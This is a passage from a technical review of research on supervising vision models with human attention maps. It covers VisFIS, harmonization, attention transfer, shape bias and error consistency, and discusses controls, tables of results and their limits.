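|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

HINT still gained 8.0 points with fixed random maps, compared with 8.1 originally. The drop in training accuracy suggests that both losses made it harder for the model to learn the usual answers, which helps only if those answers change between training and testing. On VQAv2, where they stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the maps and used a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to only 1% of the training data, the model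 reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2.

Models trained on the human data based their correct answers on a relevant region more often than models trained on wrong maps did. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

### VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, looked for a loss that would pass this test. Their models receive an image as a set of boxes, each around an object that a detector has found. Let $e$ mark the boxes that matter for the question and $u$ the rest. Then $x_e$ is the image with the unimportant boxes blanked out, $x_u$ is the image with the important ones blanked out, and $\tilde e$ is the model's importance map. VisFIS adds four objectives to the usual loss:

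| Objective | Term to minimize | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big)$ | The right answer from the important boxes alone |
| Uncertainty | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{uniform},f(x_u)\big)$ | No preference between answers when the important boxes are missing |
| Alignment | $-\cos(e,\tilde e)$ | An importance map that resembles the annotation |
| Invariance | $\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$ | No importance on the unimportant boxes |

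Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input, while alignment and invariance are forms of attention supervision. Ying and colleagues tried several methods for the importance map that needed more compute than simple input gradients, but input gradients gave the best accuracy.

The VisFIS paper describes all its annotations as human, but only one of its three datasets, VQA-HAT, has human attention maps. People made these maps by using a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph that they needed to answer a question. GQA also uses photographs, but its annotations are boxes around the objects that the question refers to. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes, and software produces its exact object masks.

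Ying and colleagues created a distribution shift by grouping questions by their first few words. For each group, they randomly chose whether the in-distribution or the OOD set would get 80% of the questions. The shift is therefore mainly in the mix of questions, not in the appearance of the images. They chose their settings on in-distribution data from CLEVR-XAI, not on the shifted questions.

The table gives percent accuracy for UpDn, the main model. The second row is a baseline that needs no annotation, because it blanks out a new random set of boxes each time the model processes an image.

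| Training | CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA, OOD | VQA-HAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random boxes blanked out | 71.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, correct maps | 72.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 69.7 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Random maps made the model worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, so regularization from the VisFIS loss can't explain the gains. This is good evidence that the content of the maps mattered. But the 10.5-point difference between correct and random maps on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the correct maps, because the random ones lowered performance. A fairer measure is the lead of correct maps over the best baseline without annotations, which was 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The gain was smallest on VQA-HAT, the only dataset of the three whose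 maps record what people looked at.

The size of the gain also depends on how the questions are split. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 7.0 points in the main OOD test, but by only 2.4 to 3.4 points when Ying and colleagues redrew the split three times. With LXMERT, a stronger model, VisFIS raised OOD accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 73.8% to 74.8%, while random maps lowered it to 71.8%.

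None of the five earlier methods tested, including GradMask and Singla and colleagues' noise method, beat the random-blanking baseline on CLEVR-XAI's OOD questions with the UpDn model. Some did better than ordinary training, so comparing them only with that weaker baseline could make the annotations look useful.

### Which objectives needed correct maps

Ying and colleagues also gave random maps to one VisFIS objective at a time and kept the correct maps for the other three. On CLEVR-XAI's OOD questions, ordinary training scored 36.8% and the full method 43.8%.

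| Objective | This objective alone, correct maps | Full method, random maps for this objective only |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 39.6% |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 44.2% |

Wrong maps lowered accuracy most through the sufficiency objective. They hid the same random boxes throughout training, so the model often had to answer without seeing the object that the question was about. Hiding a new random selection each time is a different control, because the model still sees every object on some passes, and here it raised accuracy.

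The invariance objective is the closest to RRR because both penalize importance in regions marked as irrelevant. It worked just as well with random maps, so whatever it contributed to VisFIS probably came from regularization. The alignment objective did need the correct maps, since accuracy fell by 4.2 points without them. This is some of the clearest evidence that a loss on the importance map can benefit from the map's content, although the maps here were object masks.

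### Maps that point at missing objects

The gains on photographs may be small partly because the maps often don't match what the model's object detector found. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that an annotation can mark where a cow stands when the detector has missed the cow or labelled it as something else. Training then teaches the model to rely on a box that doesn't contain the answer. In their GQA experiments, the detector found and correctly described all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions. Matching boxes to annotations by location alone marked an average of 5.4 boxes per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

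Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training inputs and required boxes to match in content as well as location. With these changes, VisFIS's lead over a model trained on the same inputs without VisFIS rose from 0.9 to 3.3 points on OOD questions, and from 1.7 to 6.3 points on the subset of those questions whose relevant objects the detector had found.

Reich and Schultz did not test random maps, so regularization could account for some of the gain. But when they kept the corrected inputs and returned to matching by location, VisFIS lost 2.4 points on that subset, which suggests that more accurate maps help. The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. They could not determine why, but the dataset's questions often depend on common sense, and its images have labels for only 80 kinds of objects, compared with 1,702 in GQA.

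### When a plausible map goes with a correct answer

Ying and colleagues examined how plausibility relates to accuracy in their models. They measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's importance map and the annotation. To measure faithfulness, they tested the model once with only the boxes ranked highest in the map and once with only those boxes removed. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence in its answer should barely change in the first case and fall sharply in the second.

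Models with more plausible maps were hardly more accurate on average (correlation 0.14 ± 0.19). Plausibility was more clearly related to accuracy across 4 million individual answers on CLEVR-XAI, but only when the maps were faithful. For those answers, the chance of being correct rose from about 12.5% with the least plausible maps to about 90% with the most plausible, while for answers with unfaithful maps there was almost no relation.

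This pattern doesn't prove that making a map more plausible will make the answer correct, since an easy question could lead to both a plausible map and a correct answer. The full VisFIS model was more accurate than the ordinary model, but its maps were less plausible, with an average rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29. Viviano and colleagues had similarly found that overlap with a mask did not predict performance on shifted X-rays.

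A second analysis tested whether a model that seems right for the right reasons on familiar data will do well on OOD data. Ying and colleagues scored each model on three measures:

- its accuracy when it sees only the important boxes;
- how rarely its answer changes when unimportant boxes are added;
- how uncertain it is when it sees only unimportant boxes.

They used 90 models to fit formulas that predict OOD accuracy, tested the formulas on 10 others, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with OOD accuracy. Adding the three right-reason measures gave 0.852, and adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861. In three other combinations of model and dataset, adding the right-reason measures changed the correlation by between −0.04 and +0.02.

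These measures therefore can't replace a test on shifted data. But the analysis covers only shifts in the mix of questions, and a measure of reliance on the background might be more informative on a dataset like Waterbirds.

### Attention copied from another model

Another way to test the importance of attention is to copy it from a model that is already robust. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, started with a large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Fine-tuning, the usual way to turn such a model into a classifier, starts from all its weights. Li and colleagues instead trained a new transformer from random weights, with a loss that made its attention match the old model's.

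These maps do not come from humans, and they contain about 10 million values per image, whereas a human attention map is a single picture. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Test images | Trained from scratch | Attention copied | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 72.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
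| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 42.9 | 45.2 |

As a control, Li and colleagues copied attention from a transformer with random weights, which lowered ImageNet accuracy to 76.3%. The benefit therefore came from what the first model had learned. Copying that model's attention produced all of the gain in ImageNet accuracy and most of the gain on shifted images, but the new model stayed 0.5 to 2.8 points behind the fine-tuned one on every shift. Lower ImageNet accuracy can't explain this gap, because the two models were equally accurate there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the robustness comes from the features, meaning what the network computes about each patch.

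Ponnock tested this with smaller transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. The copies reproduced the original model's attention nearly perfectly. On average, they were 97 times closer to it than the attention of a fine-tuned model that had started from the original's weights. Ponnock measured robustness as the share of standard accuracy that a model keeps on the four shifted benchmarks in the table. Training stopped once validation accuracy levelled off, which happened at very different times in the three runs. A second version of each run then continued to the planned 300 epochs, or passes through the data.

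| Run | Epoch when training first stopped | Robustness gap to fine-tuning | Gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 220 | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 290 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Most of the gap disappeared with longer training, while the copied attention hardly changed. Something else in the network must have improved, probably the features. Longer training also raised standard accuracy, but when Ponnock compared models with the same standard accuracy of about 88%, the gaps were also within half a point of zero. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, however, the models with copied attention kept about 71% of their accuracy even after 300 epochs, compared with 75% for the one fine-tuned model tested.

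It is unclear whether longer training would also close the gap that Li and colleagues found. Ponnock proposes testing this but did not have the budget to do so on a model of that size.

Ponnock also altered the copied attention directly, with a penalty that makes different patches draw on different parts of the image. The strongest penalty changed this property by half the difference between the copied and fine-tuned models. At equal standard accuracy, robustness changed by an average of between −0.6 and +0.8 points at every penalty strength, with no trend. With only three runs per strength, the uncertainty was at least ±2.6 points, so an effect of a few points is still possible. The penalty changed how much the patches' attention overlapped, but not whether it fell on the object or the background.

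These experiments weaken the assumption that a model with the right attention will also be robust. A human map constrains a network far less than 10 million attention values do, so the network's features can more easily depend on unstable cues. The experiments don't show that human maps are useless, because a machine's attention may itself include misleading backgrounds.

### What a convincing control needs

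Ideally, a control map should differ from the correct map only in its relation to the image. Uniformly random maps don't meet this standard because they lack the centre bias and concentration of human maps. Shuffled maps, which Knights used as a control for free-viewing maps, keep both properties and are therefore a stronger control than random noise. Another control could use the same average map for every image, to separate the effect of a general preference for the centre from that of information about each image.

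Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare attention maps in unusual detail in *GazeAct*. They recorded the gaze of operators controlling a robot, then trained a vision-language-action model with a loss that matched its attention to different maps. The table gives average success rates over six tasks, with 100 attempts per task.

| Map used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Same weight everywhere | 49.5% |
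| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by software | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Maps with no information about the scene hurt performance, so recorded gaze must have provided more than regularization. Predicted gaze, which did not require recording the operators, gave slightly more than half of the benefit of recorded gaze. No control used recorded gaze from the wrong demonstration, which would have the same general shape as the correct gaze.

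Wrong maps also need as much tuning as correct ones. In the robot experiments, recorded gaze helped with a loss weight of 0.001, but raising the weight to 0.01 lowered the success rate to 58.0%, slightly below training without gaze. Pani and colleagues compared these weights on the same trials they report as results, and describe no separate search for the other maps. Ying and colleagues also tuned VisFIS for correct maps, though the problem is milder there.

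Unequal tuning can create a difference by itself. Suppose the settings make no real difference, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will then beat the average run by about 3 points. If researchers report the best of ten runs with human maps and a single run with shuffled ones, they will usually find an advantage for the human maps even if the type of map has no effect.

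The same variation is a reason to train each version several times. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions is about ±4.5 points with three runs of each and about ±1.9 with ten. That much variation is plausible. Ponnock compared three models that differed only in their random seed and had nearly the same standard accuracy, and they kept between 43.7% and 48.0% of that accuracy on the shifted images. Most of the gains from human maps on natural images are smaller than that range.

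Finally, the models should have the same in-distribution accuracy, or the comparison may only show that one of them is better in general. In Pani and colleagues' robot experiments, recorded gaze raised the success rate by 11.0 points under familiar conditions and by 10.0 points when they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. Changing the scene therefore lowered the robots' success rate by about as many points with gaze as it did without gaze. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS also scored 3.1 points higher with correct maps than with random ones on in-distribution questions, which probably explains some of the difference on OOD questions.

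To control for accuracy, Ponnock saved each model every five epochs and compared versions that had reached the same accuracy. This takes little extra work, but the versions should also be at a similar stage of training. Two fine-tuned models with almost identical accuracy differed in robustness by 2 points. One was partway through its training schedule, and the other was at the end of a shorter one.

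## Harmonized networks and tests of human-like generalization

Attention supervision could also change which mistakes a network makes, even if it doesn't reduce their number. For the same number of mistakes, a network that fails where people do would be easier to predict. The largest effort to build such networks is harmonization, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains networks on the ClickMe maps of what people find useful for recognizing an object.

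### Agreement with people fell as accuracy rose

Fel and colleagues first measured how well 84 existing networks matched people. They computed each network's input gradients on ImageNet validation images and rank-correlated them with the average ClickMe map for each image. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated at only 0.66, so they divided every network's score by that figure. A score of 100% means the network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

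DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the best score, 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classifies an image from small patches and is right only 63% of the time.

The trend also appeared with maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which a second person, not a network, had to recognize the object. Those maps cover only 200 images but are more reliable. Shrinking the maps by a factor of 4 or 16 did not remove the trend, so noise in individual pixels can't fully explain it.

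Fel and colleagues see two possible causes. The newer networks may have become better than people at ImageNet by using real features that people overlook, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. In the first case, training a network to return to human features could reduce its accuracy. There is a clear reason to expect better OOD accuracy only in the second case.

### The neural harmonizer

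The harmonizer loss compares a network's map with the human map in four steps.

1. Compute the input gradient $g$ for the image.
2. Turn both $g$ and the human map $h$ into a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies that get blurrier and smaller. $P_i$ is the copy at level $i$.
3. Standardize each copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Call this operation $z$.
4. Set negative values to zero, which keeps only the regions of above-average importance, and measure the distance between the two results.

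Adding the classification loss and weight decay gives

$$L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(h)\big)^+\Big\|_2+\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

People mark image regions only roughly, so the pyramid includes coarse copies that a network can match without reproducing the exact pixels someone clicked. Standardizing removes the need to decide how large the gradients in relevant regions should be, because only their relative sizes matter after step 3.

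Because of step 4, the loss penalizes reliance on the background less than RRR does. Suppose a map has four regions and the object fills the first. The network's gradients are 8, 2, 1 and 1, and the human map's values are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Standardizing turns both 8 and 0.8 into about 1.7 and makes all the other values negative, so the mismatch at this scale is zero. RRR would still penalize the third of the network's total gradient that lies outside the object.

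Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on all of ImageNet, using the classification loss alone for images without a ClickMe map. Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. A ResNet-50 and a VGG16, an older convolutional network, also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people rose a lot, but its accuracy hardly improved.

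The gain in accuracy is impressive for a method of this kind, but it may be partly due to a weak starting point. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from much the same group, lists the harmonized transformer's accuracy as 75.7%, while the ViT-B that Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned started at 81.5%. Transformers trained on ImageNet alone tend to overfit, so many kinds of extra constraint might have helped. Fel and colleagues did not report a control with maps from the wrong images.

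Among the harmonized networks, accuracy did not improve with agreement. When Linsley and colleagues raised the loss weight from 1 to 10 for MaxViT Tiny, a small transformer, agreement rose from 45.3% to 59.0%, while accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%.

In the appendix to the 2022 paper, Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollout for the transformer. Its correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.38 with harmonization and 0.393 without. This near lack of change is odd, because harmonization changed the network's strategy dramatically when judged by input gradients. Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonization affects how a transformer turns visual information into a decision, not how it distributes its attention. That may be right, but a map can be plausible without being faithful to what the network computes, so either map could be misleading.

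### Where the features are and how a network uses them

Two observers can agree on which parts of a picture matter and still use them differently. One might recognize a dog from its snout alone, while the other needs the whole head. Fel and colleagues call which parts matter the "where" of a visual strategy and the way they are used the "how", and they designed a separate experiment for the "how".

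The experiment used 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles, with the colour removed. Noise covered each picture except for a single patch, which grew outwards from the most important pixel and contained between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked. The 199 participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had about 0.6 seconds in total to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". The time limit was meant to capture the first rapid sweep of visual processing, which is closer to what today's networks do than slower, more deliberate looking is.

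The resulting curve shows how accuracy rises as more of the important features become visible. Fel and colleagues drew the same curve for each network, counting its answer as "animal" if its top ImageNet category was an animal. They scaled every curve by accuracy on intact pictures, because people answering quickly make mistakes even on those.

The more accurate networks were again less like people. BagNet33 was the most human-like of the unharmonized networks. The harmonized networks were exceptions to this pattern, especially the transformer, whose curve was close to the human one. Without harmonization, the transformer used the visible features less efficiently than people did.

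This is better evidence than the change in gradients because it concerns the network's answers, which the loss did not train to match human answers. But the test still somewhat favors harmonized networks. Only patches that people had marked as important were visible, and harmonization had trained the networks to rely on parts like these. They should therefore do well whether or not they combine the parts as a person would.

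The two kinds of agreement are loosely related. Across the ordinary networks, agreement with ClickMe had a correlation of 0.51 with agreement on the timed task. For agreement with Clicktionary, which supplied the pictures for that task, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

### Harmonized networks on new tasks

None of the main results in the 2022 paper tests natural distribution shift. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and hiding most of a picture behind noise is an artificial change. The two follow-up papers from the same group measured adversarial robustness and brain activity. It is therefore still unknown how well harmonized networks do on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, where Chefer and colleagues found gains from object masks.

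*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest independent test. In one task, 91 people saw a new photograph on each of 120 trials and guessed which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like the object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on a single property, such as how metallic the object was. In the other, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and learned from the rewards. No photograph appeared twice, so participants had to generalize from the start.

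Demircan and colleagues gave the same sequences to simple linear models that used the features of 86 pretrained networks, and checked how well each model's estimates predicted people's choices. They compared harmonized networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and training data. Harmonization made some networks better at predicting human choices, but the improvement wasn't consistent. On average, it raised accuracy on the tasks themselves.

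The higher task accuracy is modest evidence that harmonized features are useful beyond ImageNet. It could also just mean that the harmonized networks were slightly better overall, as their ImageNet accuracy suggests. Demircan and colleagues didn't match the networks on ImageNet accuracy.

Networks that agreed more with ClickMe tended to predict people's choices less well (correlation −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching them on the meaning of whole images. I expect much of this correlation comes from scale instead, because networks trained on more images predicted choices better, and Fel and colleagues had found that newer, more accurate networks agree less with ClickMe.

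### Tolerance to adversarial perturbations

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks, 14 of them harmonized, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest pixel change that altered the network's answer, and they called the average size of that change the network's perturbation tolerance. They also measured whether the change fell on the parts people had marked in ClickMe. An attack that distorts a monkey's face is easier for a person to notice than one scattered over the leaves behind the animal.

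More accurate networks tolerated larger changes (correlation 0.70), but the attacks that fooled them agreed less with the human maps (−0.53). Harmonized networks tolerated relatively large changes, and successful attacks on them matched the ClickMe maps more closely than attacks on any other network. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated smaller changes than a ResNet-50 trained specifically against such attacks (14.69 versus 23.95), but was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

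The match with ClickMe follows almost directly from the training, because the attack finds its changes by following the input gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to resemble a ClickMe map. The tolerance result is more informative, but the attack took only three gradient steps per attempt, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different limit on the pixel changes, and again in a very small test with a stronger, slower attack.

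Neither result says much about new photographs, because robustness to artificial changes transfers poorly to natural shifts.

### Activity in monkey visual cortex

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), a second follow-up, compared networks with the brain. It used recordings from two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, each shifted many times so that different parts fell in the neurons' field of view. This produced a coarse map of which parts of each photograph made the neurons respond.

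Linsley and colleagues fitted a linear model from each network's internal features to the neurons' recorded activity, then tested it on a photograph left out of the fitting. Among 135 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' activity less well. Neither larger training sets nor training against adversarial perturbations helped. In the most accurate networks, the features that best fitted the neurons often responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded mostly to faces, other objects and things that tend to accompany faces.

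Six harmonized networks predicted the activity significantly better than the best ordinary network at all three recording sites, even though their training used clicks from people and no data from monkeys. Because the comparison uses the networks' features, the result also suggests that the harmonizer does more than make gradients look better.

The evidence is narrow, however, because the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe maps tend to highlight the faces of animals. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater emphasis on faces rather than a more human-like way of recognizing objects in general. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50–60% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

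### Blurring what people did not look at

van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make a network more human-like by changing its training images instead of its loss. They tracked the eyes of 48 people who were sorting photographs into 12 categories, such as dog, car and house. They then blurred the regions that had attracted few fixations and fine-tuned AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the results. A second version did the reverse, blurring the regions people had looked at. This is a useful control because both versions train on partly blurred images.

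The table gives averages over 23 runs on new, unblurred photographs. The last column instead gives the median, across photographs, of the correlation between the network's Grad-CAM map and human gaze (after a standard transformation).

| Fine-tuning images | Accuracy | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Blurred where people did not look | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked | 81.1% | 0.10 |

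Guiding the network towards human gaze made it less accurate and no more human-like. Guiding it away from human gaze clearly moved its maps away from where people look. One reason may be that the unaltered network already used the objects, so removing the background changed little, whereas removing the objects forced it to use something else.

The design also left little room for improvement because van Dyck and colleagues froze all the earlier layers and trained only a new final layer. The network could change how it weighed its existing features but could not learn new ones. The guided version lost about 76% of each picture, compared with 24% for the reverse version, yet was slightly more accurate, which suggests that the regions people looked at carry more of the useful information. Knights was more successful at bringing a network's attention closer to human fixations, but that did not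 improve its accuracy under distribution shift either.

### Shape, texture and other human-like traits

Besides comparing attention maps, researchers compare networks with people on shape bias. They measure it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the proportion of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96, and most networks score far lower. Many researchers hoped that raising the score would make networks more robust.

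Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested that hope on 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s that differed only in training, so architecture could not explain any differences between them. Besides shape bias, they measured how well each network recognized images containing only coarse or only fine detail, and which range of detail was most sensitive to added noise. They compared these traits with accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted or difficult photographs, sketches and other renditions, and adversarially perturbed images.

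No trait predicted all four kinds of accuracy. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images, with no strong exceptions. Among networks not trained against adversarial perturbations, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches and renditions, which makes sense because those images lack the usual textures. The best network on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of only 0.17, but the network with the lowest shape bias, 0.13, did 10.4% worse, so relying on texture did not ensure high accuracy.

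Some traits that set networks apart from people even correlated with better generalization. Networks that could recognize a few images stripped of all but fine detail, which look almost like noise to a person, tended to do better on everything except adversarial perturbations. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these are correlations and that the benchmarks may share shortcuts. None of their networks were trained on human attention maps. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a more human-like network will be more robust.

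*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) may be a counterexample. It reports gains in both robustness and shape bias from training that imitates the development of human vision. Its networks grouped pictures by the shape of the object, while ordinary networks grouped them mainly by the scene. So training may be able to reduce dependence on backgrounds without anyone marking where the object is.

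The premise that networks prefer texture is disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives it an unfair advantage. The texture also contains some shape information, such as the outlines of small parts. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

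Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away the texture, and 83% after they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. After a 6-by-6 shuffle, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, the network kept only 28%, while 20 human participants kept 76%. On this evidence, the network relied mainly on local shape.

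Modern training raised the ResNet-50's figure for the finer shuffle to 62%, and models trained on both images and text came closest to people overall. The difference between networks and people in 2018, when the texture experiments appeared, therefore came partly from how researchers trained networks at the time. A loss designed to correct that difference would have targeted something that changed with training methods and was perhaps the wrong thing to correct.

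An attention map can't distinguish a network that recognizes a cat by its fur from one that recognizes it by its outline, because both could assign all importance to the cat.

### Similarity judgements instead of locations

Human data can also describe how objects relate to one another. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. They adjusted the features of a large pretrained model until its choices resembled the human ones. On new triplets, the adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The highest achievable agreement is about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used this teacher model to label triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained other models to reproduce its judgements.

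This training also changed the model's internal representations. A ViT-B had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after this training it represented them as similar to other animals. The method thus weakened a misleading association with the background without using any information about where the lizard was.

Every model also became more accurate under distribution shift, gaining up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A and improving on four BREEDS tests, where the training and test images show different subtypes of the same category. When the models learned each category from a single labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

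The largest gain on ImageNet-A is similar to the one Chefer and colleagues got for ViT-B with object masks, although the models differ. It's hard to tell from the before-and-after scores how much of the improvement came from human judgements and how much from learning to imitate a large, capable teacher.

### Error consistency

A network and a person can be equally accurate and still miss completely different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure for this called error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and they agree in this sense on a share $c$ of the images, then

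$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}},\qquad c_{\text{chance}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the images, and $\kappa$ is 0. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Error consistency is a stricter test than the timed animal task, which compared average curves. A harmonized transformer could match the human curve while failing on different animals than people do. Fel and colleagues, the two follow-ups, and van Dyck and colleagues did not report error consistency. It is therefore unsettled whether attention supervision makes networks miss the same images as people, even though the harmonized networks are public and the human data exist.

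Other changes do seem to make models' errors more like people's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the errors of vision-language models on the mixed shape-and-texture pictures were more similar to people's than those of networks trained on ImageNet. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that filtering out fine detail, without using attention maps, makes models behave more like people. Greater accuracy alone is not enough. In an example with 160 line drawings, *Beyond accuracy* found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people.

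Making a model's errors more human-like may also be becoming less useful for improving its robustness. People used to be more accurate than networks on distorted images, so networks that became more human-like generally became more accurate too. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that some models now beat people on some of these distortions, so copying human errors more closely would mean those models get more images wrong.
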